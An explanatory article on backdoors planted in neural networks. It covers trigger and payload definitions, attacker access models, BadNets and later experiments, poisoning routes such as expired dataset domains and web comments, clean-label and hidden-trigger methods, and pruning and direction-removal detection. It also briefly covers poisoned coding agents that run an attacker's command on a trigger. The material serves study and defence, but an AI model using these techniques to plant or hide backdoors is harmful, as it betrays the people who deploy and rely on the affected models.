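# Backdoors planted in neural networks by training alone

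## What a backdoor is and who can plant one

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger is a property of the input that the attacker chose in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign, a phrase, a style of writing or a date. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so a test without the trigger doesn't reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors goes back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, which dealt with image classifiers. Much of the recent work concerns language models.

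### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a probability for each category; its answer is the category with the highest probability. The network calculates in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve or cut-off to each sum, and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations, and a unit that produces one is called a neuron. The architecture is the number of layers, their sizes, and the connections between them. An engineer fixes the architecture before training begins, and training then sets the weights.

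It starts from random weights and a collection of examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and the right answer $z_i$. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's answer lies from the right one, and the training program looks for the weights $\Theta$ that make the total loss smallest:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$. Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so the program adjusts the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss slightly on a few examples. Every example influences the weights to some degree, and the formula does not account for who supplied it.

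Fine-tuning is training that starts from already trained weights, usually with a smaller dataset and for a much shorter time. It costs less than training a model from scratch, which is why many people download a finished model and adapt it.

Language models mostly use an architecture called the transformer. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary network), which processes each token's numbers separately. A trigger at the top of a long document can therefore affect an answer at the bottom only if attention heads carry some record of it forward. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model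 on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, where the right answer at each position is the token that came next. They then fine-tune it on sample answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better.

### The attacker's goal, stated exactly

Let $P(x)$ be a function that equals 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Let $F_{\Theta^*}$ be the model that honest training would have produced, and $l(x)$ the output the attacker would like. The attacker wants a model $F_{\text{adv}}$ such that

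$$F_{\text{adv}}(x) = \begin{cases} F_{\Theta^*}(x) & \text{if } P(x)=0 \\ l(x) & \text{if } P(x)=1 \end{cases}$$

Two honest training runs from different random starts will disagree on some inputs, so an attacker can't be expected to satisfy the top line exactly. Gu and colleagues, whose notation this follows, require less. The owner holds back some examples for validation, and the backdoored model only has to reach the accuracy the owner demands on those. It can do so and still differ from an honest model on inputs the owner never tested. Gu and colleagues also loosen the bottom line by letting the attacker aim for either one particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

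Researchers report how well an attack worked with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without the trigger, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. A third number, the poison rate, is the share of the training data that the attacker supplied or altered. Some studies measure it in documents and others in tokens, and the two methods give different rates if the poisoned documents are unusually short or long.

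ASR needs careful reading because it depends on how successes are counted. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models to carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, with a poison rate of 0.1% in pretraining. The trigger was a certain string in the input, and the payload was a command of the attacker's choosing. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the ASR was roughly 92%. But as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 explained in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), the experiment drew 32 responses to each triggered prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the command. If the 32 draws are independent, an average success rate of about 8% per response could produce that figure, and so could one above 90%. An ASR of 92% is a stronger result for a classifier that gives a single fixed answer to each image, because the attack has only one chance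 to succeed.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker searches a trained model for a weakness that happens to exist, and has to use whatever pattern the search yields. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the pattern first and makes sure the model responds to it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because networks are designed to recognise properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. That seems right, since a defence that makes a classifier ignore tiny changes in pixels would not obviously stop it responding to a conspicuous yellow sticker that it was trained to recognise.

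Not all poisoned data is meant to plant a backdoor. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish backdoors from indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, and from targeted poisoning, which makes the model fail on one specific input chosen beforehand. The activists in TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* want to do indiscriminate damage, because they hope to make chatbots useless. An owner who measures accuracy will eventually notice that kind of damage. A backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger and doesn't change the measured accuracy.

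### Four kinds of attacker

Studies differ a good deal in what they let the attacker touch, and a result for one attacker may not carry over to another.

A data-only attacker can add or alter training examples but cannot change the training code, the weights or the architecture. Someone else runs the training in good faith.

A malicious trainer controls the whole training process. The typical victim lacks the computing power to train a model, so they send the architecture and data to an outside firm and get weights back. In the founding work on backdoors, Gu and colleagues assumed this attacker could do anything to produce those weights, including poisoning the data, changing the settings of the training program and writing in weights by hand. In practice they mostly used poisoned data, which a weaker attacker could also do.

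An attacker who has a trained model's weights can plant a backdoor without any further training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), edited the weights of trained image classifiers directly. They found neurons that the model could lose without harming its accuracy, strengthened the weights around them until they responded to the trigger and little else, and linked them to the output the attacker wanted. Across four datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and clean accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points at most. The edits required 50 to 250 sample images and no access to the training data, whereas the poisoned models built for comparison had 5 to 20% of their training examples altered. Screening the training set for poison can't detect handcrafted backdoors because the attacker doesn't alter that data.

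The last attacker designs the architecture and leaves the weights to the victim. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2023), added a connection that carries the raw image past the early layers to a small trigger detector made of fixed operations, with no weights for training to change. The detector outputs roughly zero on ordinary images and a number on triggered ones that is large enough to overwhelm the rest of the calculation. When the victim threw away all the weights and trained from scratch on a new dataset of faces, the trigger still cut accuracy to chance. The same retraining completely removed backdoors planted through poisoned data or handcrafted weights. The basic version of the architectural attack doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives, and a variant that does needs an odd-looking output layer.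 Anyone who reads the architecture carefully can also spot the path from the input straight to a late layer.

It is less clear how long handcrafted backdoors survive fine-tuning, a milder treatment. Hong and colleagues found them somewhat tougher than backdoors from poisoned data: five rounds of fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate by at most about 11%, compared with 16% for the poisoned models. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found the reverse. Their handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one round, while the one from poisoned data faded slowly. Hong's team fine-tuned on the same task and Bober-Irizar's switched from German road signs to Belgian ones, which may account for some of the difference. Bober-Irizar's team was also reimplementing a rival's method, and such reimplementations don't always perform as well as the original.

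### Why the data-only attacker is the weakest

A malicious trainer can achieve anything a data-only attacker can, by putting the same poison in the data. So can a supplier of finished weights who has enough data and computing power to run a poisoned training in private. Both can also repeat the attempt and hand over the best result, as Bober-Irizar and colleagues did when they trained each kind of backdoored model 50 times and kept the most effective. The trainer can plant a backdoor even with clean examples by manipulating the order in which training uses them, an attack the same team credits to earlier work by Shumailov and others.

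The architecture attacker doesn't fit on this ladder. This attacker can't set any weights but can build a trigger detector into the model by hand. The data-only attacker can't touch the model and depends on someone else's training run to produce a detector, but can more easily specify which wrong answer the model should give, by poisoning examples. Calling the data-only attacker "weakest" therefore describes only their access, and the resulting backdoor isn't necessarily easier to find or less damaging.

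In terms of the training formula, poisoning splits the sum in two:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big) \;+ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{poison}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x'_j), z'_j\big)$$

The attacker writes the examples in the second sum, and the victim chooses everything else, including the architecture, the clean examples, any filtering before training and any fine-tuning after it. An attacker who plants text on the web is at an even greater disadvantage. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who has no access to the training code, infrastructure, data or weights, and does not know which pages the developer's crawler will visit.

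For a backdoor to work, no matter who planted it, its trigger has to appear after the model is in use. The US standards institute NIST (2025) therefore lists backdoor attacks as the only kind that requires control over both training data and test data. The attacker doesn't need to control the test data if the trigger occurs by itself, as a date or a common word does.

### Where data-only attackers get in

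Conventional computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, but dataset builders often let them contribute data, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or send it directly to a service that learns from its users.

For the first route, Graf and colleagues estimated how much of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining text, could carry a stranger's comment into a training set. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of documents, compared with the 0.067% that Wikipedia supplies in Dolma 3, a large open training set. The team simulated the attack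 and did not post any comments. Their estimate is probably too high because it counts every page with comments, even if a moderator would have removed the attacker's. It also assumes that the attacker tries every page, which no one would do.

Shared datasets give an attacker more certainty. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired, and anyone who buys such a domain can put any picture there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections, for $60. Six of the ten datasets they examined now have the integrity checks they recommended, which let a user detect that a file has changed.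 Fine-tuning datasets are shared in a similar way, often alongside finished weights, and Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat both poisoned datasets and poisoned model files as supply-chain attacks on coding agents.

The third opening is hired or volunteer labour. NIST notes that the later stages of training a language model may rely on many people to supply sample answers and ratings. Makers of security software also buy or download labels from outside vendors.

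These attackers control different parts of a training example. The owner of a lapsed domain can change the picture but not its caption. Someone who submits files to a malware database controls the file, but its label comes from other people's antivirus tools. A dishonest labeller controls only the label. Pretraining text has no separate label because the correct output is the next token, so whoever writes a passage controls both the input and the correct output.

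There is little evidence that attackers have actually used backdoors. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The real-world incidents that Cinà and colleagues list, such as users teaching Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive remarks, involved no trigger. A well-made backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence of absence than it would be for an attack that leaves visible damage.

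## Whether one network can do the work of three

An attacker who was free to build any system at all could make a perfect backdoor by wiring three networks together. Gu and colleagues describe the arrangement for a classifier of handwritten digits. One network gives honest answers. Another is a copy of it with the output labels rearranged, so it gives the answers the attacker wants. A third network looks only for the trigger, and passes on the attacker's answer if the trigger is there and the honest answer if it isn't. With $P(x)$ as the trigger detector, the whole system calculates

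$$F_{\text{three}}(x) = \big(1-P(x)\big)\,F_{\text{honest}}(x) + P(x)\,F_{\text{attack}}(x)$$

Since $P(x)$ is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms is zero for any given input. If the detector makes no mistakes, the system is exactly as accurate on clean inputs as the honest network.

The victim would reject this design because they specified the architecture and would immediately see that the returned model had extra parts. Gu and colleagues call it an invalid attack for this reason in the 2019 journal version of their work. Their attacker can choose only the weights, not the architecture. In 2017 they therefore asked whether "the baseline network itself can emulate the more complex network". In the journal version, they ask instead whether new weights alone, in the same architecture, can introduce the backdoor. That question is about behaviour, whereas "emulate" could also refer to what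 happens inside the network.

### What would count as emulation

The word could carry three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the single network gives the same answers as the three-network system. Testing can settle this without looking inside the model, at least for inputs like those in the test set.

A stronger claim is that the network works in stages, with some layers detecting the digit and the trigger and later layers combining the two. The network could give all the right answers without these stages. It might sort pictures into twenty kinds, each of the ten digits with and without the trigger, and assign two kinds to each label. A 3 with the trigger would then be an unusual kind of 4, and no part of the network would represent the trigger by itself.

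The strongest claim is that the detector is separable, meaning that someone could find and delete the neurons or weights that detect the trigger without harming the network's answers to inputs that lack it. With three networks this is trivial, because the owner can disconnect the third. A single network that works in stages may still lack a separable detector, if the neurons that detect the trigger also help to recognise digits. Separability matters most to defenders, because pruning defences try to remove the detector from a finished model.

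### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. The baseline network has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Trained without a backdoor, this network was 99.5% accurate.

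The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in a corner of the picture. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in all the clean pictures, so no clean picture could set off the backdoor by accident. This also makes the trigger about as easy as possible for the detector to recognize. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies of randomly chosen training pictures, gave them the labels the attacker wanted, and retrained the network without changing its layout.

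In the single-target version, the attacker wants the network to label one digit as one other digit. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations. The error on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases it was 0.05 points below. At most 0.09% of triggered pictures did not get the attacker's label, and that worst case came from turning 1s into 5s. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 pictures of a 1, so 0.09% is a single picture. The other 89 attacks had lower error rates, so they must have had no misses.

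These results are less impressive than they look, because the network doesn't need to recognize the digit in a single-target attack. It can learn that a bright corner means "5" and ignore the rest of the image.

The all-to-all attack asks for more. It shifts every digit by one when the trigger is present: a triggered 3 must come out as "4", a triggered 4 as "5", and a triggered 9 as "0". Without the trigger each digit must keep its proper label. The right output now depends on both the digit and the trigger, and a little algebra shows that the network can't just add the two together. Suppose the last layer received one signal for the digit $d$ and another for the trigger, with $t=1$ if it is present and $t=0$ if not. If the layer could only add up their contributions, the score for each possible answer $k$ would be

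$$s_k = a_{k,d} + b_k\,t$$

where $a_{k,d}$ is the support that digit $d$ gives to answer $k$, and $b_k$ is the push that the trigger gives to answer $k$. This is enough for a single-target attack, since a large $b_5$ turns every triggered picture into a "5". For the all-to-all attack, a clean picture of $d$ must score higher for $d$ than for $d+1$, and the trigger must reverse that order. Only the $b$ terms differ between the two cases, so $b_{d+1}$ has to be larger than $b_d$. Going once round the digits gives

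$$b_0 < b_1 < \dots < b_9 < b_0$$

which is impossible. A network that succeeds at the all-to-all attack must therefore combine digit and trigger somewhere before the final sum, in layers whose cut-offs allow more than addition. In the three-network system, the switch does this job.

The baseline network did the work of all three. Averaged over the ten digits, its error was 0.48% on clean pictures and 0.56% on triggered ones, compared with 0.50% for the honest network. The three-network system would have had an error of about 0.50% on both, because its two classifiers are the same network with different labels and its detector would make no errors, given how easy the bright corner is to spot. The 0.06-point gap on triggered pictures is about six pictures in a test set of 10,000. The trigger raised the error most for 2s, from 0.29% to 0.78%, or roughly five more pictures. The error on 1s,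 7s and 8s was slightly lower with the trigger than without it.

On MNIST, one network gave the same answers as three, to within a handful of pictures. The honest and attacking classifiers do almost all the same work, so a single digit recogniser can serve for both if something shifts its answer at the end. This extra work is small, and Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, infer from the success of such attacks that networks have learning capacity to spare. The MNIST experiments don't test a payload that has little in common with the original task, which would take up more of that capacity.

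### Traffic signs

A traffic-sign detector is a harder test because the trigger can appear anywhere in the picture, at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a larger network that finds the signs in a photograph taken from a car and classifies each one as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoor was meant to make the network classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign.

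| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | not applicable | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Average accuracy on clean images was comparable to the honestly trained network's, as they say, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell with every trigger, by 12 points for the bomb. An owner who checked each category separately might well notice this. With only one network per trigger, some of the drop could be chance variation between training runs.

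In a second attack, the aim was only to make the network fail, so the poisoned examples carried a wrong label picked at random. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The honest network classified 82.0% of the same pictures correctly, so the sticker covering part of the sign explains little of the drop. Accuracy was below 2% in each of the three categories, far lower than it would be if the network's answers were unrelated to the sign. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and always giving the same answer would be right for one whole category. To be wrong so consistently, the network must still identify the sign and then give a different answer. Its output therefore depends on both the sign and the trigger, as in the all-to-all attack on digits.

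Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive if someone reused the network for another country's signs. They kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored American network and replaced its three fully connected layers with new ones, trained from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five categories. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built the same way from an American one without a backdoor was 72.7% and 70.2% accurate. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the first Swedish network and 2.5 points in the second, so the backdoor accounts for most of the larger drop.

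The surviving effect was weaker and less precise than the original. The Swedish network still classified most signs correctly when the trigger was present, and the attacker could no longer choose its output. This is some evidence that the computation happens in stages. The convolutional layers still detected the trigger after the layers that had turned it into a payload were replaced, but the new layers had not been trained on the trigger and so had not learned to handle the resulting signal.

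### Looking for the detector

Gu and colleagues drew pictures of the filters in the MNIST network's first layer to see how it registered the trigger. In both all-to-all networks, one for each trigger, they identified by eye filters that appeared to be dedicated to the backdoor. A filter slides over the whole image, so one that responds to an isolated bright dot doesn't by itself register that the dot is in the right corner, and later layers have to supply the position.

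They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks. They think this is partly because the stickers appear at so many scales and angles, and suggest that the network builds up its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes. In the last convolutional layer they did find something. They averaged each neuron's activation over clean pictures, averaged it again over triggered ones, and subtracted:

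$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_n(x'_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_n(x_i)$$

Here $a_n(x_i)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on a clean picture and $a_n(x'_i)$ is its activation on a triggered one. Three groups of neurons stood out. Gu and colleagues concluded that these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present, and that the trigger doesn't affect other neurons.

The averages don't support quite so much. Activations in this layer can't fall below zero, so an average close to zero on clean pictures means that the neuron is inactive on nearly all of them. But a neuron with a high average on triggered pictures may fire strongly for some and not at all for others. A neuron whose average doesn't change may still be affected, because the trigger might raise its activation for stop signs and lower it by as much for warning signs. Such changes are quite likely here,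 since this is the network trained to give random wrong answers, and its output depends on the sign as well as the trigger. Even a large difference between the averages can't show that a neuron causes the payload, because it might only respond to yellow squares while other neurons produce the wrong answers.

Gu and colleagues ran one experiment that interferes with these neurons. They multiplied the weights leading into them by a constant, to make them respond more strongly, and then built Swedish networks from the altered model. At the highest strength, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%, so the neurons help cause the failure. But accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which counts against the "only if" half of the conclusion. The layer passes on positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In the journal version, Gu and colleagues scaled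 both the weights and the constant that each neuron adds to its sum, which multiplies positive outputs and leaves zeros unchanged. If the neurons had output zero on every clean picture, the new layers would have received the same numbers as before, and clean accuracy would have changed only by chance. Some clean Swedish signs must therefore activate these neurons.

Deleting neurons tests the causal claim more directly. Liu and colleagues, including two members of the *BadNets* team, first found the same pattern of average activations in a speech recogniser and in a face recogniser whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses. They then removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs, and stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by a little over 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to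 35% for traffic signs. The speech result is the most informative because that backdoor shifted each spoken digit by one, like the all-to-all attack on MNIST.

That is good but rough evidence that the detector in those networks is largely separable. The backdoors stopped working only after Liu and colleagues had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. Many of those neurons were inactive on all inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how few neurons the backdoor needs. Liu and colleagues also designed an attack that puts the clean and the triggered behaviour on the same neurons. Ordinary training tends to reserve neurons for the trigger, but an attacker who controls the training process can avoid this.

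In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeatedly removed the smallest weights from a poisoned image classifier until over 99% were gone. The remaining network had an attack success rate of 94.49%, while its accuracy on clean images had dropped to 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. These two figures don't show whether the network still detected the trigger, because a broken network that gave the attacker's chosen label to every image would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10%. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring how often the pruned network gave that label to clean images.

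Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that even attacks designed to hide in the input and in the activations leave identifiable marks in the weights.

The most thorough search for a separable signal in image models is by Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each one as a token. It also has a summary token that collects information from the patches, and it classifies the image from that token's final state. Every layer adds its output to a running list of numbers at each token, called the residual stream. Karayalçin and colleagues started with the same kind of average difference that Gu's team had plotted, using pairs of images with and without the trigger. They treated the result as a direction $r$ in the residual stream,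 and then removed that direction from every set of weights that writes to the stream:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - r\,r^{\top} W$$

With $r$ scaled to length 1, the new weights produce the same output as the old ones, minus its component along $r$. Across 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The models now classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, compared with 2.1% before. The edit involved no retraining, so the trigger had evidently not destroyed the information needed for the correct answer.

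The same study found evidence that the backdoor works in stages. Adding the direction to the tokens of a clean image, a form of steering, can activate the backdoor without a trigger. For a sticker-like trigger, steering all the tokens at once worked from the earliest layers. Steering only the summary token had almost no effect in those layers, but its effect rose steeply over two or three later layers. This is what one would expect if the model first detects the trigger in the patches where it appears and only later moves that information to the summary token, which decides the answer. For faint triggers spread across the whole image, this rise came in earlier layers.

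The study's result has two limits as evidence about the three-network comparison. First, removing a direction stops the model from passing on the detector's result, but doesn't locate the weights that do the detecting, which may overlap with those for ordinary vision. Second, all the attacks in the study had a single target class, so a constant push towards one answer would be enough to produce the payload. We don't yet know whether a single direction could also control an all-to-all backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues also needed to know the trigger to find the direction, and they don't offer the edit as a defence. Researchers have since traced backdoors in language models to particular attention heads and other components, which is closer to finding the detector.

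### What needed more than poisoned data

An attacker who controls only the training data could not achieve all of the *BadNets* results. Gu and colleagues assumed a malicious trainer, and in some of the MNIST attacks they changed the training settings because the training error would not otherwise settle. An honest trainer who kept the usual settings might have produced a poor backdoor or a visibly bad model. The Swedish attack depends on the victim reusing convolutional layers from a poisoned model, so such an attacker would need someone else to train that model and publish it. Scaling the weights takes more than poisoned data, and the best-known number in the paper, the 25% average drop in accuracy that the abstract gives for the Swedish network, fits a scaled version. That version was 45.1% accurate on triggered signs, where the honest network was 70.2% accurate. Poisoning alone had lowered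 accuracy only to 61.6%.

The attacks also used a lot of poisoned data. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues tried poison rates from 10% to 50%. Higher rates made the backdoor more reliable and the clean answers slightly worse, but 10% was enough. When Liu and colleagues reproduced the attack that makes the traffic-sign network give random wrong answers, they added a copy of every training image with the trigger in it. Someone who trains the network can easily add that much, but an outsider who slips images into somebody else's dataset will rarely supply even a tenth of it.

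Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, measured how often backdoors work when the attacker can only poison the training data. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, with a poison rate of 0.2%, and counted a success whenever a triggered image received the label the attacker had assigned to it. A single-target backdoor succeeded 87.8% of the time. When they divided the categories into five groups with a different target for each, success fell to 50.7%. The all-to-all attack, in which each category's target is the next category, succeeded 43.8% of the time.

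Part of the reason is probably that the poison is spread thinly. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 0.2% means 100 poisoned ones. In a single-target attack, the network learns one simple rule from all 100. An all-to-all attack leaves only about ten for each category, and the network has to learn ten different consequences of the same trigger. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories, Wang and colleagues found that attacks with 20 or more targets failed completely at a poison rate of 0.5% but worked at higher rates. An attacker who controls only the data can get one network to imitate the three-network system, but needs considerably more poison when the payload depends on the input as well as the trigger.

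## The published kinds of trigger and poisoned example

An attacker who can tamper only with the training data chooses the trigger and the poisoned examples. Researchers have varied both since 2017, at first mostly on image classifiers. The trigger is what the network must learn to detect, and the poisoned examples determine how much detecting it lowers the training loss.

### Examples with the wrong label

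The oldest method is dirty-label poisoning, the mislabelling that Gu and colleagues used. Each poisoned picture's label contradicts its content, so the trigger is the only feature the poisoned pictures share that predicts their label. A network that learns to detect the trigger can fit all of them with one rule.

Gu's team used poison rates of 10% and above. In the same year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a far lower rate could work. The researchers trained a face recogniser on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted the trigger, a pair of glasses, onto pictures of other people and labelled those pictures with the target person's name. With 57 poisoned pictures, about 0.01% of the collection, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. The attacker knew nothing about the architecture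 and had seen none of the training pictures. But the poisoned pictures came from the same video collection as the training set, and a real outsider might not be able to match it so well.

When a dataset has many categories, a tiny overall poison rate can still be a large share of one category. The average person in the collection had about 470 pictures, so adding 57 poisoned ones would make them roughly a tenth of all the pictures under that person's name.

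A much narrower backdoor needed only five poisoned pictures. Its trigger was one photograph of a face, and the payload appeared when the network was shown that photograph or a slightly noisy copy of it. The attack worked in all ten runs. The network only had to memorise one picture, whereas a backdoor triggered by glasses has to work on any face.

Wrong labels are easy for a person to spot. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, planted 100 mislabelled pictures among 50,000 and used a simple classifier to pick out the 300 whose labels looked least plausible. About 20 of the 100 were in that group, and anyone checking it by eye would have noticed the wrong labels.

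### Examples with the right label

Turner and his co-authors therefore asked whether a backdoor could work if a person would accept the label on every poisoned picture, an approach called clean-label poisoning. The simplest version, which adds the trigger to correctly labelled pictures of the target category, hardly works. On CIFAR-10, they put the trigger on a quarter of the target category's pictures, or 2.5% of the training set, and the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten categories. A network can already recognise a bird by its shape, so it gains little from learning that birds sometimes come with a pattern in the corner.

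Turner and colleagues solved this by slightly altering the pictures to make them harder to classify. They either used an image generator to move the pictures towards another category or added the kind of small change that turns a picture into an adversarial example. A person still saw a bird, but the trigger was now the more reliable clue for the network. With the second method, 75 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed more than 50% of the time for half of the categories. Without the alterations, fewer than 300 poisoned pictures had no useful effect.

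Their measurements during training support this explanation. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures, the network got them wrong throughout training, so it must have been relying on the trigger to get them right. When all 5,000 pictures of the target category carried the trigger, the finished network failed on clean pictures of the entire category, because it had learned to recognise the category by the trigger alone.

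Another experiment shows that a backdoor can fail even when the network detects the trigger. Turner and colleagues replaced their adversarial alterations with random noise. A little noise strengthened the backdoor, but a lot ruined it. They suggest that a very noisy picture contains nothing that competes with the trigger, so the network learns only a weak link between trigger and label, too weak to outweigh the evidence in a sharp picture of a dog. The adversarial alterations worked better because they add evidence for a wrong category, and the trigger has to overcome that evidence during training.

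This attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure and had access to similar data. When Turner and colleagues prepared the poison with a different architecture and a different dataset, the attack was weaker but still clearly more effective than plain clean-label poisoning.

### Examples that never contain the trigger

A trigger that is visible in the training pictures can reveal the attack even if the labels are right. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. To a person, each poisoned picture looks like an ordinary member of the target category, but its activations in a late layer of the network resemble those of a picture from another category with the trigger on it. The victim downloads a pretrained network and trains only its last layer on the poisoned set. That layer learns to give the target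 label to such activations, so it also gives that label to pictures with the real trigger.

In this attack, the network's earlier layers already respond to a coloured patch, as they do to most shapes, so the network doesn't have to learn to detect the trigger. The poison only changes what the last layer does with that response. The attacker therefore has to know which pretrained network the victim will use, and the victim has to leave most of it unchanged. In a test where the victim retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on triggered pictures rose from 50% to 65%, so the backdoor was weaker. When only the last layer was retrained, hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. Saha's team found that the network classified 43.7% of triggered pictures correctly when poisoned with 100 hidden-trigger pictures, and 42.4% when poisoned with 100 mislabelled pictures of the *BadNets* kind.

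Those tests had only two categories. With 20 categories, the trigger made the network label 69% of pictures from one chosen category as the target, but only 31% when the pictures could come from any category. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of the pictures, since a small set of poisoned examples can't match the activations of all of them.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) made a hidden trigger work on networks trained from random weights. (The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, about language models, is a different work.) Because such a network has no fixed activations to imitate, Souri's team altered the poisoned pictures so that they would move the weights in roughly the same direction as mislabelled pictures with the trigger. The attacker prepares the poison on a stand-in model, and the results depend on how closely that model resembles the victim's. Poison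 prepared on one architecture, ResNet-18, succeeded about 30% of the time on other architectures. Preparing it on a mixture of stand-ins raised the average to 54%, even though the mixture left out the victim's architecture.

The main results of the five studies are as follows.

| Study | Data | Poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy (honest network) | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
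| Gu and colleagues | MNIST, all-to-all | 10% or more | 99.4% | 99.5% (99.5%) | Control of training |
| Chen and colleagues | Faces of 1,283 people | about 0.01% | about 90% | 97.5–98.0% (97.8%) | No knowledge of the model |
| Turner and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.15% | over 50% for half the categories | 87% (no apparent change) | Architecture, training procedure, similar data |
| Saha and colleagues | ImageNet, two categories at a time | 5.9% | 56% | 98.2% (99.3%) | The pretrained network |
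| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 73–85% | 88.0–92.2% (88.2–92.3%) | Architecture |
| Souri and colleagues | ImageNet, all categories | 0.05% | 41–44% | 67.8–68.6% (69.8–71.9%) | Architecture |

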